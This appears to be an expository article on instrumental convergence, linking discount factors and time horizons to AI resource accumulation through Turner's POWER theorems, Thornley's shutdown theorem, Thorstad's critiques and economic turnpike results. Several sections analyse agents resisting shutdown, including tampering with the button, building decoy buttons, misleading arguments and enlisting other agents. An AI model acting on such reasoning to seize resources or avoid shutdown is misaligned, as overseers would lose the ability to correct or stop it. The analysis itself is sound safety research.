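# Patience and the gathering of resources: when does an agent accumulate whatever its goal?

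## Discount rates, horizons and resources that serve many goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. It belongs to the theory of rational agents and features heavily in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. The usual examples of instrumental goals are money, energy, computing power and political influence. These are flexible resources, which their owner can later use for almost any purpose. An agent that gathers them in the same way whatever its final goal is practicing goal-neutral accumulation.

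The claim that agents gather resources whatever their goal holds only for agents that give later outcomes enough weight, because gathering resources means giving something up now for a later benefit. Short statements of the claim tend to leave out this condition. Someone who cares about nothing after Friday has no reason to plant an orchard, whatever they would have done with the apples.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

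The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) said that more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals.

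Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses the running example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. He points out that it would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The argument depends on time in several ways. A resource acquired early is useful for longer, and the robot can keep rivals from using it. An improvement in efficiency takes effort once and helps for the rest of the robot's life. These are reasons for a robot that cares about its future games. A robot that cared only about the current game might still want a faster processor immediately, but it would gain nothing from a tutor whose lessons take a month.

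The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis the form that most later authors use. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises the chance of achieving the agent's goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom noticed the condition about time, but mostly in asides. His case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future". In a footnote on why an unrivalled superintelligence might decline to develop some technology, he mentions "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment".

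An agent with a modest goal can still have an incentive to accumulate resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as no other action serves the goal better. A time limit on the goal is more promising than a limit on its size, because it removes the later period in which the resources would have been useful.

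Philosophers still dispute whether the thesis holds even for patient agents. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the earlier arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, and offered a formal model. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's desires are drawn at random. Alexander Turner and co-authors defined POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

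Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers how humans would fare in competition with unaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. (The name comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetric game can adopt a winning strategy that the opponent was supposed to have.) If the assumption holds, people who start with half of all resources, and with aligned AI to help them, should end with about half of the influence. This requires the best way to gain influence to be the same whatever one wants it for, since otherwise humans could not copy the AI's strategy. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise to use in arguments.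 Wei Dai objected in the comments that an AI deferring to its user's short-term preferences might lose to one that plans far ahead.

### Discount factors, discount rates and horizons

An agent's discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of an outcome for each period that the outcome lies in the future. The usual symbol is γ in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, and often β in economics. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it comes one period from now, 81 if it comes in two periods and about 35 if it comes in ten. The agent's total is then

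R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a γ near zero makes the agent short-sighted and a γ near one makes it value future rewards more strongly. Discounting has a technical use as well: it keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. So a discount factor in a piece of software may reflect an engineer's wish for well-behaved mathematics as much as any view about how much the future matters.

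Economists often express the same preference as a discount rate, ρ. *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (Beals and Koopmans, 1967) gives the factor as 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5% a year is a factor of about 0.952, and a rate of 100% is a factor of 0.5. A high rate means a low factor and an impatient agent. How patient a given factor is depends heavily on the length of the period. A factor of 0.99 per year is patient, but a factor of 0.99 per day compounds to about 0.026 over a year, a yearly discount rate of roughly 3,800%.

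A time horizon is how far ahead outcomes still count for an agent. Sometimes it is a fixed end date, after which nothing counts. An agent that discounts by a constant factor γ each period has no such date, but its weights on successive periods, 1 + γ + γ² + …, add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as a rough horizon. This is 10 periods for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Rewards beyond this horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, the first ten periods carry only about 65% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a stricter "effective horizon" as the span that holds all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. The last column below uses a fraction of 5%.

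| Discount factor | Discount rate per period | Rough horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Periods holding 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 29 |
| 0.952 | 5% | 21 | 62 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The same work treats a fixed end date as a special case of discounting, in which the weights after that date are zero. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.99 always looks about 100 periods ahead, while an agent with an end date has fewer periods left to provide for as that date approaches.

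As an agent becomes more patient, an option can first gain value and then lose it. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of a fork where one branch brings nothing, then a gain of 50, then a loss of 50. With discount factor γ, the branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. A very impatient agent gives the gain little weight, a very patient one gives the loss almost as much weight as the gain, and only agents in between take that branch.

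### When waiting beats spending

The simplest model of accumulation has one stock of resources, which its owner can consume or leave to grow by a factor G each period. The owner's value is linear in consumption, so consuming twice as much brings twice the value. One unit consumed now is worth 1. If the owner waits n periods, the unit grows to Gⁿ units, which are worth (βG)ⁿ today, where β is the discount factor per period. Waiting is therefore better than consuming now only if βG is greater than 1.

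If the stock grows by 5% a period, G is 1.05 and the owner waits only if β is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952. If the stock doubles each period, the owner waits if β is above 0.5. In both cases, the owner waits when the stock's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. Waiting requires a horizon of more than 21 periods at 5% growth, and more than two periods if the stock doubles. The discount factor an agent needs in order to accumulate therefore depends on how fast resources grow, though arguments about accumulation often say that it must be "near one". For example, an agent too impatient to hold government bonds may be patient enough to invest in something that doubles every year.

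Small differences around the threshold compound. With G = 1.05, an owner with β = 0.96 values a unit left to grow for 100 periods at about 2.2 times a unit spent today, while an owner with β = 0.94 values it at about 0.27 times.

The rule does not depend on the owner's goal. Suppose one owner turns each unit into three postage stamps and another turns it into seven meals for the hungry. The three or the seven multiplies both the value of spending now and the value of spending later, so it cancels, and the rule is the same for both owners. This holds only if the conversion rate stays the same over time. Someone who wants to save a species that will die out next year, for example, should spend now, however patient they are.

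Kamihigashi and Roy (2004) give the rule in a footnote to *Dynamic Optimization with a Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Technology*. When βG is below 1, the best plan is to consume everything immediately. When it equals 1, the owner is indifferent among a wide range of plans. When it is above 1, the patient case, no best plan exists, because spending later is always better and an owner who always postpones never consumes anything. With a fixed end date, the best plan would be to wait until that date and then spend everything.

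Kamihigashi and Roy avoid the problem by assuming that growth runs out once the stock is large enough. The rule then applies to each additional unit, and the owner stops adding to the stock when the growth on one more unit just offsets the discounting. For example, suppose a stock of x yields 10√x units next period, from which the owner must set aside whatever it wants to keep. An owner with β = 0.5 settles at a stock of 6.25 and consumes 18.75 a period. With β = 0.9, the stock is 20.25 and consumption is 24.75. The highest consumption that any stock can sustain is 25 a period, from a stock of 25. In their more general model too, the best stock comes close to the one that sustains the most consumption as the discount factor approaches one. So patience also determines how much an agent saves, if it saves at all. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) identifies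 a degree of impatience beyond which investment stops entirely and the economy quickly uses up its capital.

Bostrom considers a harder version, in which an agent discounts the future at a constant rate but cannot keep multiplying its stock by a fixed factor G, because nothing travels faster than light. The stock grows only polynomially, so its percentage growth per period falls even as the amounts added get larger. Bostrom argues that expansion need not stop being worthwhile, because discounting shrinks the value of the resources used to launch a probe in the distant future and the value of the resources it brings in by the same factor, up to a constant. That constant reflects the delay between launch and harvest, and this is where the βG condition applies. If the delay is 100 years and β is 0.9 a year, the harvest has to be worth about 38,000 times the resources used. Bostrom expects a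 single self-reproducing probe to open up a large part of the observable universe, so this requirement may be easy to meet. With the same delay and β = 0.5, a one-kilogram probe would have to bring back more than half the mass of the Sun.

### Three things called short-sightedness

A fund manager might buy nothing that pays off after the end of the quarter because she retires that day and does not care what happens next. She might care but be unable to forecast more than three months ahead. Or she might have formed her habits around her bonus, because her employer has always paid her on quarterly results. Her purchases today look the same in each case, but a better forecasting tool would give her a new reason to look further ahead only in the second.

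An agent with a low discount factor is short-sighted in the sense that it cares little about later outcomes. This is the kind of short-sightedness in the βG rule, and it is a matter of what the agent values.

An agent that cares about distant rewards may still plan only a few steps ahead, because looking further takes much more computation. With four possible actions at each step, there are over a million different sequences of ten steps. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the effective planning window as the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead to make the best choices for the whole task. Most of its tasks are undiscounted, so an agent can give the last reward full weight and still lose nothing by looking only a few steps ahead when this window is short.

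*POMRL* (2022) similarly separates the discount factor used to judge results from a lower one used to plan. An agent that has learned how the world works from little data will make errors that grow with the length of its plans, so it may do better by planning as if it were impatient. As the data improve, the best planning horizon lengthens. The agent's values stay the same throughout, so an observer who took its short plans for indifference to the future would be wrong.

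Issa Rice drew this distinction in the comments on Christiano's essay, listing time discounting and the reach of an agent's search as separate senses of "short". Christiano agreed that they were independent, and said the reach of the search seemed to him to be a question of how good an AI is at optimizing. Task length, meaning how long a job takes a skilled human, also concerns ability rather than time discounting, because an AI that can complete a week's work need not care about anything beyond the week.

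In myopic training, the designers reward each action or short episode and give no credit for anything that happens later. This does not by itself determine what the trained system values. The system might be indifferent to everything after the episode, or it might have longer-range aims that happened to score well within each episode, much as a student graded on weekly tests can leave school with a thirty-year plan.

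Four positions build on these ideas. The first is that sufficiently patient agents accumulate resources whatever their goals. The second applies the same reasoning to safety, proposing that short horizons can keep AI from gathering power. The third, implied by some economic arguments, is that impatient owners lose their share of all wealth to patient ones, which would be bad for people whose AI faithfully serves their impatience. The fourth, in contrast, is that an AI can gather resources for an impatient principal, the person or group it acts for, without falling far behind. The disagreements are about how patient an agent must be before it accumulates resources whatever its goal, whether training on short horizons produces short-sighted AI, and whether patient owners gain wealth share in real economies.

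## Power-seeking theorems at low and high discount factors

Theorems about reinforcement learning make precise the claim that patient agents gather resources whatever their goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) held an environment fixed, varied the agent's goal, and asked which actions would be best for most goals. Some of their theorems hold at every discount factor, but those that apply to the widest range of environments hold only for an agent that does not discount. As a precedent, Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal in economics.

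### Options and POWER

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects in each period it spends there. A policy fixes which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues leave the reward function unspecified at first, so that it can represent any goal.

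The running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or step into a dead end that it can never leave. On the left, an entrance leads to two rooms, A and B. The agent can stay in A for as long as it likes, but after one period in B it has to go back to A. On the right, an entrance leads to rooms C and D, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. Room D therefore seems to offer more control over the future than room A, and room A more than the dead end.

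POWER puts a number on this. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward of the state itself, V(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy earns starting from s, and E averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The fraction in front divides by that sum, so POWER is the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can get, averaged over goals. Without the fraction, the number would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

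Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the dead end the agent collects the same reward forever, and on average it is 1/2. From room D the agent can pick the better of two rooms and stay there. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of D is 2/3. Neither figure depends on γ.

From room A, the agent can be in whichever of A and B it prefers in the next period. In the period after that it is in A either way, because an agent that prefers B has to return and an agent that prefers A has no reason to leave. The agent therefore gets 2/3 on average in odd-numbered periods and 1/2 in even-numbered ones. Each even period has γ times the weight of the odd period before it, so the weighted average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

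| Discount factor | Dead end | Room A | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| near 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The three states rank in the same order at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, but the gaps between them vary. An agent that cares almost only about the next period has nearly as much POWER in room A as in room D, because the drawback of room B comes one period later. A patient agent gives that drawback almost full weight, so its POWER in room A falls to 7/12.

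### What "most goals" means

These figures are calculated on the assumption that every state is equally likely to be valuable. A different distribution can reverse them. If the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, for example, the dead end has the most POWER.

Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" without choosing a distribution. They start with any reward function and form a family by reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members support it as contradict it.

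For example, suppose one of the eight states has a reward of 1, another has 0.6 and the rest have 0. There are 56 ways to assign these rewards. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, going right is best in 22 of them, going left in 17 and the dead end in 11. In the remaining six, both rewards are in states that the agent can only pass through, so all directions are equally good. "Most" is a weaker claim here than in everyday English, because going right is best more often than going left but still in fewer than half of the cases. The definition also allows ties. If only one state has a reward, going left and going right are best equally often.

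Right is better for at least as many reward functions in the family as left, because the right side contains a copy of the left side. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the two sides gives another member of the family that makes right better. Swapping does not always turn a reward function that makes right better into one that makes left better, since the agent can stay in either C or D on the right but only in A on the left.

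### Which theorems need patience

Any sequence of visits that the agent could make on the left has a counterpart in the copy on the right, with each visit in the same period. Discounting therefore affects both sides equally, which lets Turner and colleagues prove two results for every γ from 0 to 1. First, a state whose options include a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Second, an action that leads to such a set of options tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal, provided the agent cannot reach the same states by another route. They suggest, for instance, that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it would only remove options.

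These results hold even for agents with little patience because the extra options come without delay or sacrifice. But they require symmetries in the environment that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy.

Even in their example, the tendency vanishes for a fully greedy agent. At γ = 0, the agent looks only at the reward of the next state, so the rooms beyond the entrances make no difference. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, the left entrance, the right entrance and the dead end are equally likely to have the highest reward, and each direction is best with probability one third. The theorem still holds in this case, but only with equality. With uniformly distributed rewards and an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, the probabilities become about 47% for right, 29% for left and 24% for the dead end.

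The remaining results concern this long-run average, the limit as γ approaches 1. An agent maximising it ignores any reward earned along the way and considers only the states, or cycles of states, in which it could end up. The environment therefore no longer needs to contain a step-for-step copy. If one set of possible endings contains a copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the endings outside them, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Turner and colleagues expect this theorem to apply to many common reinforcement learning environments, such as a building with three similar rooms.

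Without the step-for-step match, the larger set of endings may be further away, and the agent then needs patience to pursue it. Suppose a room next door gives a reward of 0.5 per period, and a room ten periods further on gives 0.9, with no reward in between. The agent goes to the farther room only if 0.9 × γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.5, which requires a γ above about 0.943. At γ = 1, the length of the journey doesn't affect the choice.

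The theorems apply to shutdown, which designers often represent as a terminal state that the agent can never leave. If an agent could instead end up in any of n other states and stay there, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, the probability that shutdown has the highest reward is 1/(n + 1). In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a "game over" screen, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal in the long run to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes shutdown as an extreme way of closing off future options.

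The result about where the agent ends up doesn't determine the path it takes. It implies that a robot with no time preference tends not to stay forever at one particular spot in a room, but the robot may well cross that spot. Tending not to stay in a state forever is the same as tending not to enter it only if the state has no exit.

POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so for an agent that discounts slightly, provided γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues left to future work whether the action is also optimal for most goals at such discount factors.

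An action that leads to less POWER can also be more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example at γ = 1 in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER is an average over goals, so large gains on a minority of goals can raise a state's POWER even when going there is the worse choice for most goals.

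These theorems concern options and endings, not resources. Money or energy would come in only as something that widens an agent's options. The paper conjectures, for γ near 1, that optimal agents accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. That restriction fits the simple savings model, in which an owner who could spend now has to wait for the stock to grow. Accumulating means taking steps to reach a larger set of options, and the theorems that hold at every discount factor apply only where the agent doesn't need to take such steps.

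### Short-term and long-term options

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that impatient agents may seek power in different places from patient ones, rather than simply seeking less of it. When γ is 0, rewards are independent and identically distributed, and actions are deterministic, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors. States beyond those successors have no effect.

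Suppose an agent can move to a plaza or a corridor. The plaza has five exits, which all lead to the same final state. The corridor has one exit, to a hall from which the agent can reach any of 100 final states. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n states is worth n/(n + 1) on average. For an agent with γ near 0, the plaza has a POWER of 5/6 and the corridor has 1/2. For an agent with γ near 1, the plaza has a POWER of 1/2, because only its final state matters, and the corridor has 100/101.

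The order reverses at a γ of about 0.40. If ten states, instead of the one hall, lie between the corridor and the 100 final states, it reverses at about 0.81. So an agent can prefer long-term options at a discount factor well below 1 if those options are near and numerous.

Turner concludes that greedier optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term POWER and very patient ones long-term POWER. If so, two agents with the same goal but different discount factors may gather quite different things.

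The thesis also shows that if an agent with γ = 1 can stay where it is, staying is among the actions that seek the most POWER. This is because POWER counts everything the agent could eventually reach. An agent that does not discount loses nothing by delay, so it already has all the POWER it could expect to gain by moving. Accumulation at γ = 1 therefore does not appear as rising POWER. By contrast, an agent that discounts does gain POWER by moving closer to the same options.

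An agent can also seek POWER without holding on to it. Turner gives an example in which, at every discount factor, a policy seeks the most POWER in one state and the least in the next, and compares it to a consumer who earns money to spend it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that agents that care about the long term are more likely to want to keep power for a very long time, while myopic agents are more likely to give up a particular kind of power once they are done with it.

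### Patience and the off-switch

Turner's theorems depend on counting possible goals, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines what follows from the preferences of a single agent. *The shutdown problem* (2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proves in his third theorem that agents with a little patience will sometimes achieve less now in order to influence whether someone shuts them down later, and that more patient agents will give up more. So an agent may tamper with the shutdown button even though doing so takes time, energy and computing power.

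The theorem assumes that a number, called a utility, can represent how well the agent achieves its goals in each period. It has four general conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility in every period and the same time of shutdown.
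- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. It never treats them as simply incomparable.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.

Patience, the condition about time, applies to particular trades. In a history with utility i in an early period and j in a later one, the agent is patient about a sacrifice of size e if it would give up e early to gain ke later, and would refuse an extra e early if that meant losing le later. An agent that discounts by γ per period meets this condition for consecutive periods whenever k and l are both above 1/γ, so a more patient agent meets it at smaller values of k and l.

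The proof compares the history that continues to j with one in which someone presses the button just before j. By Completeness, there are three possibilities. If the agent prefers to continue, Transitivity implies that it would sacrifice e early to continue and receive j + ke, rather than keep e and shut down. If it prefers to shut down, it would turn down an extra e early to shut down and avoid receiving j − le. If it is indifferent, it would do either. In every case, it would give up e to influence whether the button is pressed.

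Thornley illustrates this with an agent that gets one unit of utility for each fact it discovers. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and is indifferent between shutting down and surviving for a period without discovering anything. Then it prefers discovering nothing now, preventing the shutdown and discovering 101 facts in the next period to discovering 50 facts now and shutting down. It will therefore use the resources that would have brought it the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

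This agent is not very patient. A discount factor of 0.5 per period is enough for it to give up 50 facts now for 101 in the next period, since half of 101 is more than 50. With γ = 0.9 it would give up as many as 90. If shutdown would prevent it from discovering 101 facts in every later period, the number it would give up now to avoid shutdown would rise much faster with γ, from as many as 101 at γ = 0.5 to about 909 at γ = 0.9 and about 9,999 at γ = 0.99.

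The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a period. In Thornley's framework each action begins a new period, so for an agent that acts once a second, a factor of 0.5 reduces the weight of anything ten seconds away to about a thousandth. He expects that an agent with no patience at all, which maximized utility only at the next step, would appear to be "flailing wildly". He thinks more patient agents are both more useful and more willing to tamper. He finds deliberately training agents to be impatient promising, but notes that it would work only if tampering always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

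Patience determines how much an agent will sacrifice to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, while its goals and beliefs determine whether it wants the button pressed. An agent that expects its future to go badly by its own standards will make sacrifices to get the button pressed, and larger ones if it is patient. The theorem therefore does not imply that patient agents want to survive.

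Giving up Completeness is one way to escape the theorem. An agent might have preferences only between histories of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards such preferences in simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can extend the game by pressing a button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an example in which the game lasts two periods, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent would press it and collect more coins, but the trained agents choose at random between the two lengths and play well within whichever they get. When they choose the shorter game they miss the extra coins, and Thorstad objects that this loss grows without limit as one adds coins that only the longer game can reach. An agent of this kind can be perfectly patient within a history of fixed length, so its indifference to shutdown does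 not come from a short time horizon.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their work: the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Many real tasks are only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The authors write that their results do not mathematically prove that a hypothetical superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize.

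POWER assumes an optimal agent that knows every route to every state, so it counts options that a real agent would never find. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it seems wrong to say that the person choosing a ticket has the power to win. They describe an environment with five endings, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that has learned nothing acts at random and has an expected reward of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent knows how to reach the three easy endings, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

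The less informed agent has the most real control in a different part of the environment from the one where formal POWER is highest. An agent that has not discovered the distant options can therefore look impatient even with γ near 1.

Turner's thesis partly answers the objection by extending the results to decision procedures that are "parametrically retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can direct them at different outcomes. Optimal choice is only one such procedure, and Turner argues that useful ways of training AI are often retargetable too. He also finds that a greater proportion of the settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. The results therefore depend less on optimality, but they leave open what discount factor, or what substitute for one, a trained system will have.

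This point counts less against Thornley's theorem, because he models an agent after its training and makes no assumption about the reward function behind it. His agent need not be optimal, but its preferences must be complete and transitive. The theorem does not apply to a system whose preferences change with the list of alternatives, because such a system violates Option Set Independence. But an agent that fails Thornley's conditions may still tamper with the button for other reasons. Thorstad grants that some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but he doubts that we can infer much from this about situations in which a catastrophe is at stake.

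### Counting goals and predicting them

Counting reward functions gives a forecast only if the functions are about equally likely to arise. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some functions in a family may be more likely than others. They add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This worry is reasonable, but the theorems do not prove that specifying such a function is hard.

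Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the count of reward functions better reflect training. As Thorstad describes their model, an agent learns some reward function that leads to the best possible behaviour in every state it visited during training. They assume that all such reward functions are equally likely. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states, including a "recurrent" state, one it can always return to. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the recurrent state gives a new function under which shutdown is not optimal, if γ is high enough. With many recurrent states available, functions that favour shutdown become a small minority.

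Because this result requires a high γ, it belongs with Turner's theorems about the long-run average. For a short-sighted agent, the recurrent state might be too far away to be worth reaching. Thorstad criticizes the other assumption, that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that the person walks away, because what they have learned about right and wrong carries over to the new case. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems generalize similarly, if imperfectly, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

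This objection is as strong at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 1. Patience still matters for any agent whose goals would benefit from more options, but we can't infer from it how common such agents will be.

Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals. Staying in operation could serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting human preferences, and a catastrophe would set back many goals. So to predict that an agent will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, one has to specify which goals it has and how much weight each gets.

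He makes a similar point about Thornley's first theorem, according to which an agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop anyone pressing the shutdown button. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is also evidence, because if people are urgently trying to shut a system down, continuing is probably harmful.

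Thornley worries that nobody knows how to make such deference reliable. Developers can train an agent not to block the button, but it might still use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or enlist other agents, and a patient agent will give up more to find a method that its training didn't cover. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Patience makes this disagreement more important but doesn't settle it. A patient agent that believes the warning and cares about the harm will give up more to be shut down, because it puts more weight on future harm, but one that doesn't care has more to gain by continuing to run.

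## Growth theorems in which the final goal barely changes the path

Turner's theorems are about options, but economists have older results, the turnpike theorems, about stocks of goods. If an owner wants a particular stock at a date far enough away, the best plan uses the fastest-growing mix of goods nearly all the time. The owner's final goal affects the plan in only a limited number of periods.

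In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the result after the turnpike, an American toll road. Someone driving between two distant towns should usually get onto the turnpike even if it is out of the way, and leave it near the destination. Between neighbouring towns, the local roads are quicker. Samuelson had conjectured the theorem in an unpublished memorandum in 1949, and the book gave a nearly complete proof for two goods, covering only paths near the turnpike. Radner (1961), in *Prices and the Turnpike*, removed both restrictions.

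### Three owners with the same plan

Suppose three owners each have 100 machines and care only about what they own after ten periods. One wants cattle, one timber and one salmon. Machines double in number each period, while cattle, timber and salmon grow by 10%. An owner can convert machines into the same number of units of another good, but this takes one period, during which those machines do not double.

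If the owner who wants cattle converts all the machines in the first period, the herd grows to about 236. If the owner doubles the machines for nine periods and converts them in the tenth, the herd is 51,200. Converting them in the ninth period would bring only 28,160, because growth in the last period would be 10% instead of 100%. The numbers are the same for timber and salmon, so all three owners double their machines for nine periods, and someone watching them during that time could not tell which owner wanted which good.

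| Horizon in periods | Final goods if the owner converts first | Final goods if the owner converts last | Share of periods in which all three act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 110 | 200 | 50% |
| 10 | 236 | 51,200 | 90% |
| 20 | 612 | 52,428,800 | 95% |

With a one-period horizon, the agreement disappears. None of the owners wants machines for their own sake, so one produces cattle straight away, another timber and the third salmon.

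The discount factor doesn't affect the ranking of these plans, because they all deliver their payoffs on the same date and discounting multiplies every payoff by the same number. Patience matters only through the length of the horizon. If the owners could choose when to stop, the βG rule would apply, and they would keep doubling their machines only if their discount factor were above 0.5.

The horizon must be longer if the owner has to give something up to get onto the turnpike. Suppose someone who wants cattle starts with 100, and turning ten cattle into one machine takes a period. This owner does better to keep the herd if the horizon is shorter than seven periods. Over six periods, keeping the herd yields 177 cattle and going through machines yields 160, while over seven the figures are 195 and 320.

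### Radner's argument

Radner used John von Neumann's 1937 model of a growing economy. In this model, each production process uses up some goods at the start of a period and yields others at the end. Doubling a process's inputs doubles its outputs. A used machine counts as a different good from a new one. Labour is itself an output, which workers produce by consuming food and other goods. No scarce natural resource limits growth.

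Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a path of fastest balanced growth, on which every good grows by the same factor α each period. He also proved that there are prices at which no process yields outputs worth more than α times its inputs, and the processes used on the balanced path yield outputs worth exactly α times their inputs.

The proof needs a score for how well a final stock serves the owner. One such score is the number of complete sets of the wanted goods in the stock. For example, if a set is two cattle and one unit of timber, a stock of 20 cattle and 15 units of timber scores 10. The argument then has five steps.

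1. Value the whole stock at von Neumann's prices. Since no process does better than α, this value grows by at most a factor of α each period.
2. Decide how far a mix of processes must be from the balanced one to count as off the turnpike. Radner showed that there is then a number δ, less than 1, such that the value grows by at most δα in any period spent off the turnpike. Every such period therefore loses at least a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the growth factor.
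3. If the starting stock is worth V and the owner spends τ of T periods off the turnpike, the final stock is worth at most δ^τ × α^T × V.
4. The owner could instead have thrown away goods until the rest were in balanced proportions, and then stayed on the turnpike throughout. If the trimmed stock scores s, this plan ends with a score of α^T × s. The best plan must do at least as well.
5. Only relative prices matter, so we can scale them until no stock's score exceeds its value. Steps 3 and 4 then give α^T × s ≤ δ^τ × α^T × V.

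The term α^T cancels, which leaves

τ ≤ ln(V/s) / ln(1/δ)

The horizon T no longer appears in the formula. If s is a tenth of V and each period off the turnpike loses 5%, the owner spends at most 44 periods off it. That is up to 44% of a 100-period horizon, but less than half a percent of a 10,000-period horizon.

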